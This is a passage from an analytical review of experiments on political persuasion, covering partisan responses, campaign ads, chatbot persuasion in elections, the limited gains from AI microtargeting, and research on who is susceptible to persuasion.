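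Abortion is an example of what worried the critics. Democrats and Republicans held almost identical average views on it in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved in opposite directions since. Coppock suggests polarizing cues may be one reason. Another possible reason is that people changed parties to match their views on abortion, which would move the party averages apart even if nobody changed their mind.

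Little pointed out that parties can also move apart because their members see different information. Suppose every message moves everyone 1 point in its direction. If Republicans see nine messages for a policy and one against it, while Democrats see one for it and nine against, Republicans rise by 8 points and Democrats fall by 8. The parties end up 16 points further apart even though each message has the same effect on both.

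Survey experiments remove this difference by showing people messages they might never have chosen to see. Sides doubted that results from such forced exposure reveal much about how public opinion changes outside a survey. Coppock himself names group cues and unequal exposure as the most likely reasons the parties disagree, but his claim is about how people respond to a message once it reaches them.

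Warning people that a chatbot is biased against their party can make it less persuasive, though it still changes their views. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had each discuss it with ChatGPT. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a 0-to-4 scale among those who read the warning, 28% less than the 1.20-point drop among those who didn't. The warning had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

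The true reduction may be larger than 28%. Everyone in the study started out agreeing with the misconception and everyone talked to the chatbot, so some of the 1.20 points may be the ordinary drift of high scores back toward the middle. Both groups would have drifted alike, so this doesn't affect the 0.34-point difference between them. The warning told people whose side the speaker was on, not which party held the view, so it isn't quite a group cue in Coppock's sense.

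People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, as someone defending their party might, but they still moved toward the chatbot's position. Druckman drew the same distinction in discussing the book, arguing that the absence of backlash doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because Coppock neither measured nor changed people's motives. Little and Mutz both thought that motivated reasoning was more likely to shrink an effect than to reverse it. If they are right, motivated reasoning would usually lead people to move in the same direction by different amounts, as in the flat-tax experiment.

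### Fifty-nine advertising experiments

Nearly all the advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested during the 2016 presidential campaign promoted or attacked a party's candidate, so they were full of group cues. The researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with about 34,000 people between March and Election Day. Each week of testing, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched one or two campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement, and then rated the candidates on a five-point scale.

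On average, an advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.05 points in the direction its makers wanted. Effects differed between experiments, with an estimated SD of 0.07 points after allowing for sampling error, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the advertisements moved ratings in the opposite direction, and one in ten had an effect of at least 0.14 points, nearly three times the average.

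In absolute terms, the same figures imply that large effects would be rare, with only about one in forty advertisements having an effect above 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The SD is uncertain, and a formal test couldn't rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well (*p* = 0.09). The SD also describes how average effects vary between advertisements, not how effects vary between people.

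The results for smaller groups are less uniform. Coppock and colleagues also estimated each advertisement's effect separately by viewers' party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. The effects on candidate ratings were small but varied, with an SD of 0.15 points, and a test firmly rejected the idea that they were all equal (*p* = 0.0002). The same test found no sign of differences in the effects on voting intentions (*p* = 0.96). If the effects on ratings followed a bell curve with that SD and an average of about 0.06 points, more than a third would be below zero. However, the parallel persuasion hypothesis is about policy views, not opinions of candidates.

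Some of the variation came from whether an advertisement favored the viewer's own party. Advertisements that favored the Democratic side moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while those that favored the Republican side moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans moved by 0.04 to 0.05 points whichever side an advertisement favored. Averaged over all the advertisements, Democrats moved 0.035 points further than Republicans, with a standard error of the same size. These results are some evidence that a message's effect depends on the viewer's party, but little evidence that one party is easier to persuade in general.

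The study also shows how selective publication could create a belief in large differences. Coppock and colleagues imagine that journals had published only the statistically significant results. Readers would then have known of three advertisements that backfired, one of them by nearly half a point, and one that succeeded by more than half a point. Theorists would have looked for explanations in the content or timing, even though most of the variation was sampling error.

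### Chatbots in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conversations instead of an advertisement. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100.

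The table shows the average gap, in points, between people who had talked to one chatbot and people who had talked to the other. The middle columns give the researchers' statistical estimates for people whose earlier preference was one standard deviation to the left or right of the average. In the United States, these are roughly committed Harris supporters and committed Trump supporters.

| Election | Everyone | Left-leaning voters | Right-leaning voters | *p*-value for the left–right difference |
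|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.04 |
| Canada | 10.0 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 0.41 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 0.23 |

Both camps responded in all three countries. Right-leaning voters responded somewhat more, but the difference is statistically significant only in the United States, and barely so there. The effect varied much more by country than by camp, and was over three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. In their replies to the referees of the paper, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that new facts made less difference. They also warn against generalizing from American presidential elections, which provide much of the evidence for small effects.

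Each figure in the table combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, which can hide a difference between supporters and opponents. If each chatbot moved its candidate's opponents by 2.5 points and supporters by 0.5, the combined figure would be 3 points for both groups. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots did have more effect on opponents. Theories of backlash predict the opposite. But the scale alone could produce this pattern, because someone whose preference for Harris is 98 out of 100 can move only 2 points closer to her.

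Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, and more than half of Trump's supporters had already answered 100% before the conversation. Among the rest, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those already at 100%, the difference was only 0.8 points. Harris's supporters ended up more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, by 5.2 points among the less certain and 0.5 points among those at 100%. Much of the gap between certain and less certain voters arises because people at 100% could not go any higher, so it doesn't show that the less certain were five or ten times as easy to persuade.

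The chatbots changed voting intentions by similar amounts among both candidates' supporters. The pro-Harris chatbot raised her share of the vote by 2.1 percentage points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4, and neither increase differed significantly between the two groups. The same was true in Canada. Lin and colleagues think the changes were similar because the chatbots won over some opponents and made some supporters more willing to vote.

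Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on people with firmer views, asking 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. A chatbot arguing for the measure raised support among 99 strong opponents by 14.8 points out of 100, and one arguing against it lowered support among 209 strong supporters by 5.6 points. The opponents seem to have moved further, but the two groups heard different arguments, which may explain the difference.

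### Arguing against what people already believe

The same problem affects a larger study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which ran an experiment with 6,157 Americans in November 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view, and a control group had no conversation. The table shows the average effects in percentage points.

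| Model | Opponents who came to support the policy | Supporters who stopped supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

With every model, the effect was about twice as large on people who started with the more conservative view. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may argue better for the Democratic position, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, the conservatives who sign up for online surveys may be unusual, or the result may be peculiar to these two issues. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because supporters and opponents heard different arguments, each against the view they already held.

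A fifth possible explanation is the way the answers were counted. People answered on a five-point scale, but the percentages in the table show only whether they supported the policy, not how strongly. If opponents held their view more weakly than supporters did, the same change of opinion would make more of them switch sides.

Neither party was consistently more persuadable across these studies. Republicans moved further in the flat-tax experiment, where the argument came from their own side, but people with conservative views also moved further in the study by Chen and colleagues, where it came from the other side. Democrats moved slightly further in the 2016 advertising study, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

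People's prior opinions predict how far they will move more consistently than their party does. Vargiu and Nai describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. The most persuasive chatbot setup shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. In the American election experiment, a candidate's opponents also moved further than supporters. People who already agree have less room to move, so the larger effect on opponents doesn't show that they are more susceptible. But it is strong evidence against the idea that arguing with the other side backfires.

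### Age, education and trust in AI

Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for other traits that predict who responds to a chatbot. They gave the algorithm about 19 traits for the Canadian and Polish experiments and estimated the effects on participants it hadn't learned from. They found no evidence that gender, education or race made a difference. Older people and people more involved in politics responded somewhat less, while people who trusted AI responded more. The most important predictor was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland.

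The researchers added this analysis because a referee asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others. The same referee then objected to treating the results as confirmed, since the paper contained more than 40 statistical models without correcting for the number of tests. The published supplement labels the forests "exploratory post hoc analysis". The findings on political involvement and trust in AI are more believable than the rest because they recurred across experiments.

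The failure to find a difference by gender, education or race is limited evidence that these groups respond alike. In the Canadian study, the average effect was about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The difference in effect between two equal halves of that sample would have a standard error of about 2.6, so if the effect were 12 points for men and 8 for women, the study would probably not detect the gap. Setting aside part of the sample for testing makes such a gap even harder to find.

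*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also reports a somewhat larger effect among participants who had trusted the platform beforehand, and among its heaviest users, although most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. However, trust may not be a sign of general susceptibility, since someone who trusts chatbots may be easy for a chatbot to persuade but hard for a politician or a neighbor.

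In *Conversation Among Critics*, Druckman complained that Coppock's book doesn't explore ability and motivation, even though, according to a long line of psychological theories, a message's effect depends on whether people are able and willing to think about it. The advertising study left out the same kind of traits because it used many short surveys instead of a few long ones. Even political involvement, a rough measure of motivation and knowledge, predicts responses to chatbots better than gender, education or race does. The experiments that found small differences between groups may therefore have compared the groups that are easiest to identify rather than those that differ most in how they respond.

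## Experiments that tailor the message to the person

If each message moves Democrats and Republicans, or men and women, by similar amounts, a persuader gains little by writing a separate version for each group. People might still differ in which message persuades them most, for reasons other than party or gender. To test this, researchers give some participants a message chosen or written for them and others a message meant for everybody.

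### The value of tailoring

Write e(*i*, *m*) for the effect of message *m* on person *i*. The most that tailoring can add is

value of tailoring = average over *i* of [ max over *m* of e(*i*, *m*) ] − max over *m* of [ average over *i* of e(*i*, *m*) ]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. The difference can't be negative, because a persuader who tailors can still send everyone the same message.

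Suppose a council is campaigning for a tram line in a town where half the residents rent and half own their homes. It has one leaflet about cheap fares and another about rising house prices. The table gives made-up effects on support, in points out of 100.

| Group | Case 1: fares | Case 1: house prices | Case 2: fares | Case 2: house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Owners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
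| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.5** | **4** | **2** |

In case 1 the fares leaflet works best on renters and the house-price leaflet works best on owners, so giving each group its own leaflet raises the average effect from 2.5 to 3.5 points. In case 2 the fares leaflet works best on both groups, so tailoring adds nothing, even though renters respond three times as strongly as owners.

The value of tailoring also depends on how many people the best all-round message doesn't suit. In case 1, the fares leaflet is the wrong one for owners, who make up half the residents. They lose 2 points each, so tailoring is worth 1 point on average. If only 10% of residents were owners, it would be worth 0.2 points.

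An experiment can overstate the value of tailoring by using a weak comparison. In case 2, a council that picked a leaflet at random for each resident would get an average effect of 3 points. A "tailored" campaign would get 4, a third more, but only because it had dropped the weaker leaflet. In case 1, matched leaflets get 3.5 points and deliberately mismatched ones get 1.5, a difference of 2 points, which is twice the true gain. Only a comparison with the best single message measures the value in the formula.

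In practice, persuaders know a few traits of each person, not how each message would affect that person. The most they can gain is given by the same formula, with e(*i*, *m*) replaced by the average effect of the message among people who share those traits. Knowing more traits can raise this maximum but never lower it. But persuaders have to guess which message suits which traits, and if they guess badly, their tailored messages can do worse than sending everyone the best single message.

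### Choosing among tested advertisements

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested advertisements on one set of people and used machine learning to predict from people's traits which would work best on them. They then showed new participants the advertisements chosen this way and compared the effects with those of the advertisement that had done best overall and of one picked at random.

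When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, microtargeting beat these simpler strategies by 70% or more on average. Most of that advantage came from one of the study's two policies, with little sign of it for the other. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where the researchers used the method to choose which policy to raise with each person. The 70% is also relative to a small effect. If the best single advertisement moves people by 2 points, a 70% improvement adds 1.4 points.

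According to MIT Sloan, targeting people by several attributes at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, did no better than targeting them by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." He seems to have meant that detailed profiles added nothing to targeting by a single trait, which campaigns have long done, not that the 70% result was wrong.

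The other traits may have carried no useful information, or there may have been too few people to learn from. Three yes/no traits divide a sample into eight groups, so each prediction is based on about an eighth as many people. A persuader may then pick the wrong advertisement for a small group often enough to cancel the benefit of the extra detail.

### Asking a language model to write for a profile

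A language model can write a new message for any profile without test data of this kind. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no overall advantage for accurate targeting, but it also reports results for each issue. The 8,587 American participants each read a GPT-4 message of about 200 words, except for a control group that received no message. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised agreement.

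| Issue | Written for the reader's traits | Written for the wrong traits | Written for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Weighted average** | **4.8** | **3.1** | **6.2** |

On NATO, a message tailored to the reader's own traits did much better than one tailored to someone else's, so the traits made a difference. But the untargeted message did even better. NATO would have looked like a clear success for microtargeting if the study had compared only matched and mismatched messages. On China too, the untargeted message beat the accurately targeted one by a statistically significant margin.

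GPT-4 received one to nine traits from a list that included age, religion, occupation and party. Each additional trait changed the effect by about 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper suggests that the strongest case for a policy may be the same for everybody, and that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe or write for a stereotype that puts real members off.

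The overall result is still compatible with a modest benefit from targeting. Targeted messages did 1.4 points worse than untargeted ones on average, and the reported *p*-value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, a response to two psychologists who study tailoring, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result doesn't show that AI is unable to make persuasion more effective by personalizing it.

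Another experiment offers a clue to why profiles help so little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two studies, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how far teachers should bring political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single message written for anyone
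- a single message written for the participant's profile, which included age, religion, income, occupation and party
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn conversation in which it asked questions meant to help participants persuade themselves, a technique called motivational interviewing

Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did about as well as the generic one, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest.

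Argyle and colleagues then had a language model summarize each message's argument in one sentence. The full texts of generic and tailored messages were recognizably different, but the one-sentence arguments overlapped heavily. When given a profile, GPT-4 had mostly changed how it presented its case rather than the case itself. The researchers wanted similar arguments in every condition so that they could test customization without also testing argument quality, but this meant they learned more about tailored presentation than about tailored arguments.

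### Ratings and changes of mind

Some studies find that tailored messages have an advantage, but many of these measure how people judge a message, not whether it changed their minds. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched advertisements to openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty. In four British studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how persuasive they found ten political advertisements, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

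The researchers used a language model to score how well each advertisement's text should appeal to open people, and measured the distance between that score and the reader's openness. When the distance shrank by one standard deviation, ratings of real Facebook advertisements rose by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. The gain was 0.03 points for versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit either more open or less open readers, and 0.01 points, just short of statistical significance, for versions rewritten by the older GPT-3.

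Simchon and colleagues argue that such effects add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match moves 2,490 people in every 100,000 over the midpoint of the scale. But crossing that midpoint means rating an advertisement as more persuasive than not, which someone can do without changing their vote. The researchers defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves more than 80% of the variation in attitudes unexplained. It also doesn't show that raising an advertisement's rating by making it more congenial would change attitudes correspondingly.

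The choice of outcome helps explain why reviewers have summed up this research in opposite ways. Kellogg Insight, a magazine published by Northwestern University's business school, says the common theme of the research is that individualized messages do better than generic ones. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) agree that people see messages tailored to their personality as more persuasive. But they found three studies that measured attitudes after targeted and untargeted messages from a language model, and none showed a significant difference.

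The same caution applies to research on warnings. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people pop-up warnings with political advertisements that might match their personality. The matched advertisements remained more persuasive despite the warnings, so disclosure alone may be a weak remedy for whatever advantage they have.

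### Personalization compared with other ways to persuade

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults. Participants talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, except for a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

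The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

1. They added the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations together with those participants' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts.
3. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same information which of several draft replies would persuade best, and sent the participant the winner.

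Across all three methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The table compares this with other changes. "Post-training" is the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's March 2025 post-training instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
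| Reward model picking replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picking replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

Personalization works, but it raises the effect by only about 5%, and how a company trains its model can matter eight times as much. The gap is smaller for commercial models, where adding a reward model helped only slightly more than personalization did. The gain from asking for facts also may not carry over to other models. In an experiment with 12,988 people, Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It lowered GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

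Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people differ little in how they respond to different messages. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that the information used to tailor the messages predicts little about which message will suit whom. It doesn't show whether some people are easier to persuade in general, and the benefit of tailoring could be much larger for a few people than the average of 0.43 points.

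Even the impersonal chatbot could answer participants' objections and pick up on what they cared about, because they exchanged an average of seven turns with it. The 0.43 points are what background information added to this. In the same experiments, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.9 and 3.6 points more persuasive, respectively, than fixed messages by the same models. Part of this larger gain may come from adapting to what people say, and part from giving them more arguments over a longer time.

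Argyle and colleagues saw no such benefit from conversation. Their chatbot had the participant's profile in both kinds of conversation, so they had no untailored conversation to compare. Even with the profile and six turns, the chatbot produced no clear gain over one generic message. With roughly 300 people in each condition of each study, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, and would have needed about twelve times as many people to detect a gain of 0.43. Their null result is therefore compatible with the small positive result in *Science*.

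### The debate study

The best-known large effect comes from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which participants debated a human or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side (95% interval 26% to 161%). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, and Salvi and colleagues' study was the only one that used personalization.

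The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with a human, so it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring alone. GPT-4 may argue better than an ordinary person recruited online even when it knows nothing about the person it is talking to. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. If that comparison is about as precise as the reported one, the information would have to raise the odds by about 70% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The study would almost certainly have missed a benefit as small as the one in *Science*.

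Across the seven studies, Hölbling and colleagues found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 SD), although results varied widely. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show that language models are generally more persuasive than people. However, the debate study measured opinions before and after the debate, so its outcome is stronger evidence of persuasion than a rating of an advertisement.

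Differences in what the studies compared and measured explain most of the disagreement in this research. Experiments that compare tailored messages with a good generic one and measure attitudes find a gain of less than a point or no detectable gain. The exception is Tappin and colleagues' result for one policy. They tested real advertisements on people beforehand, while the other researchers relied on a language model to guess what would suit whom. Testing beforehand may be a better way to find out who responds to what, but the result could also be peculiar to that policy.

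### Matching the speaker to the listener

A persuader can also keep the message and change who delivers it. Campaigners often assume that voters listen more to someone like themselves, and a chatbot can adopt any persona. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with human speakers in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*. They combined eight American experiments, with 6,139 people in total, on immigration, abortion, prejudice against transgender people and hostility between the parties. Six of the experiments used door-to-door canvassers, and the other two had Democrats and Republicans talk by video.

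The experiments assigned people to speakers at random or nearly so, which let the researchers test whether conversations had more effect when the two people shared a race, gender or age group. A shared race added 0.007 SD (standard error 0.028) to an average effect of about 0.10 SD. The 95% interval runs up to 0.06 SD, so a shared race might still make conversations about 50% more persuasive, but Broockman and colleagues estimate that it would have to add about 0.10 SD to be worthwhile for a campaign. In a separate survey, 80% of the academics and campaigners who responded expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race.

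Some results are too imprecise to support a conclusion. Among voters of color, the estimate for a shared race was −0.013 SD with a standard error of 0.087, so the true effect could be a benefit larger than the whole average effect or an equally large drawback. Only 5% of pairs shared all three of race, gender and age. The shared trait often had nothing to do with the topic, and a match may matter more when it does, such as when a mother talks to another mother about schools.

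Broockman and colleagues offer an explanation from psychology. When people pay little attention, they rely on surface cues such as who is speaking, but a conversation makes them think about what the other person says. That would also fit the weak results for demographic tailoring by chatbots.

### Richer information about the listener

Two studies from 2026 tailored conversations to something other than demographics. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk individually with Americans about transgender rights, fitting its arguments to each person's moral values. They wanted to see whether AI could approximate conversations with trained canvassers, which reduce prejudice but are expensive to repeat at scale. The study tested the conversation as a whole, so measuring the effect of the moral tailoring would require a comparison with an equally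 good conversation that ignored the person's values. There is some reason to doubt that the tailoring helps, since in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to reframe its argument in moral terms made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Sensed but Not Told* by giving a chatbot physiological data about its listener. Twenty-four people recruited through a university each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The chatbot always argued against an opinion the participant held. In half the conversations, the headset secretly or openly sent the chatbot changes in the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and the chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone.

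In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side with sensing than without (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

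An effect of 0.57 points is about 9.5% of the scale, more than twenty times the benefit of personalization in the *Science* study. But it is much less certain. With 24 people, the interval runs from 1% to 18% of the scale, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

The study also can't show that the signals caused the effect, because the chatbot received the signals and the instructions together. The instructions may have changed its style regardless of the data. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, and the conversations were shorter. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both signals and instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions and in 7 when it had only the signals. The model evidently needed both to adapt visibly, but this doesn't show that it inferred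 anyone's feelings correctly. Wei and colleagues could have learned more by sometimes giving the chatbot another person's heartbeat, much as Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write for the wrong traits.

If the result holds up, the best message for a person may depend on whether they are tired, anxious or bored at the moment. The formula leaves out this kind of tailoring because it treats the best message for each person as fixed. A system that follows someone through the day might pick up these states, which demographic profiles don't record.

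### Is a demographic profile too thin?

Most of these experiments gave the persuader a few facts about each person that are also true of millions of others. An assistant that has talked with someone for months may know their worries, whom they trust and which arguments have swayed them. Weak results from thin profiles may not predict how persuasive such an assistant would be.

A simple model shows what the weak results leave open. Suppose a persuader has ten messages that work equally well on average, and how well each suits a given person follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points. Let *r* be the correlation between the persuader's predictions of that fit and the truth, so that *r* is 0 for pure guesswork and 1 for perfect knowledge. If the fits of the ten messages are independent of each other, then

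gain from tailoring ≈ 1.54 × *r* × *s*

where 1.54 is the average of the highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve. A gain of 0.43 points is what one would see if *s* were 0.28 points and the predictions were perfect. It is also what one would see if *s* were 2 points and the correlation were only 0.14. In the first case, more information would add nothing. In the second, perfect knowledge would raise the gain to about 3.1 points, more than a third of the average effect of a conversation in *Science*.

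Some evidence suggests that thin profiles don't fully explain why personalization adds so little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words, which should be far more useful than age or religion for an argument on that topic. Personalization still never added more than a point. GPT-4 also did no better with nine demographic traits than with one, although even nine may be a poor guide to what persuades a person.

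None of the experiments, however, let the persuader learn from how the same person had reacted to earlier attempts. The reward model in *Science* learned from other people's conversations, and a participant's written reasons show what they think but not what has changed their mind before. In the phone company's campaigns, past reactions were by far the best guide for choosing recipients, but it is unknown whether they would help as much with choosing messages.

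The models may also have made poor use of the information they were given. All the chatbots in these tailoring experiments, including the one in the heart-rate study, date from May 2025 or earlier. A model that relies on stereotypes when it reads a profile has a low *r* however long the profile is, and a more capable model might use the same facts better.

Months of contact with an assistant could make it more persuasive even without tailoring, because people may come to trust an assistant that has been useful and accept more of what it says. Argyle and colleagues raise a similar possibility about human persuaders, for whom knowing the other person may help mainly by creating a bond. An experiment that compared a familiar assistant with a new one would not separate the effects of trust and tailoring.

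A cleaner test would keep the familiar assistant and vary only the history it draws on when it argues. It would use their own history for a random third of users, a stranger's history for another third, and no history for the rest. Comparing the first group with the third would show what tailoring adds to a good general argument, and comparing the first with the second would show whether the content of the history matters. Detecting a benefit of half a point would take thousands of users in each group.

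## Studies that look for susceptible individuals

A persuader who can't match messages to people might still gain by finding the people who are easiest to persuade with any message. Psychologists have looked for such people since the 1950s, mostly by testing whether a personality trait or an ability predicts who changes their mind. The correlations were often weak, and some changed direction from one study to the next. One explanation is that the same trait can make a person easier to persuade in one way and harder in another.

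### Taking a message in and yielding to it

The psychologist William McGuire argued in 1968 that a message changes someone's mind only if they take it in, by noticing and understanding it, and then yield to it. In simplified form:

chance of persuasion = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding after taking it in

The political scientist John Zaller applied a similar model to public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People who follow politics closely come across more political messages but are also better at recognizing and rejecting the ones that conflict with their values.

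Suppose a council posts every home a leaflet about its tram line, and the residents fall into five equal groups by how much they know about local politics. The percentages below are made up.

| Knowledge | Take the leaflet in | Yield if they take it in | Persuaded by the posted leaflet | Persuaded if everyone takes it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Low | 30% | 70% | 21% | 70% |
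| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| High | 70% | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| Very high | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The posted leaflet is most persuasive in the group with a middling level of knowledge. The correlation between knowledge and being persuaded is exactly zero, because the rise in persuasion up to the middle group cancels the fall after it. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that knowledge is irrelevant, even though it is the only thing in the example that makes some residents easier to persuade than others.

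The last column shows what would happen in an experiment that made sure everyone read and understood the leaflet. The correlation becomes −0.57, and the least informed residents are the easiest to persuade, though the posted leaflet hardly affected them. Who seems susceptible therefore depends partly on how the message is delivered. A chatbot may be more like the experiment than the posted leaflet, because it can keep explaining an argument in simpler words until the user understands it.

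Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled the research on two traits in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992). People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with low or high self-esteem, as McGuire's model predicts. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no peak at moderate intelligence. Perhaps nearly everyone could understand the messages in these studies, so the results depended mostly on how readily people yielded to them.

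### Talk2AI

Carrillo and colleagues looked for susceptible chatbot users in a study called Talk2AI. In spring 2025 they invited 2,545 Italian adults, of whom 814 completed four weekly conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset of 3,080 conversations. Each participant discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with one model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral for all four weeks.

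Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their own position, and each conversation then ran for ten rounds. Afterwards they rated how strong their original arguments were, how much the conversation had changed their views and how human the chatbot seemed. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

The researchers trained an algorithm to predict these answers from people's traits and features of the conversations. It explained 34% of the variation in reported opinion change. People reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher *need for cognition*, meaning they enjoyed effortful thinking. Trust was the strongest of these predictors.

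These results don't support the claim in the paper's title that language models can persuade "only" susceptible people. Every participant talked to a chatbot about their topic, so there was no comparison group for what people would have reported without persuasion. Suppose trusting participants reported an average change of 60 points and distrustful ones 40. If both groups would have reported 35 after just writing about the topic, the chatbot added 25 points for the trusting and 5 for the distrustful. But if trusting people give higher answers anyway, and would have reported 55, the chatbot added 5 points for both groups. The algorithm could predict the answers equally well in both cases.

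The outcome was also people's own impression of how much they had changed, and an agreeable person may be readier to tell researchers that a conversation made a difference. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the answers as a subjective sense of having been influenced, and they found that people who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less so. *Personalized to Persuade* gives another reason for caution, because agreeable people in that experiment reported more trust in the chatbot, but trust didn't explain the effects of the chatbot's style on persuasion.

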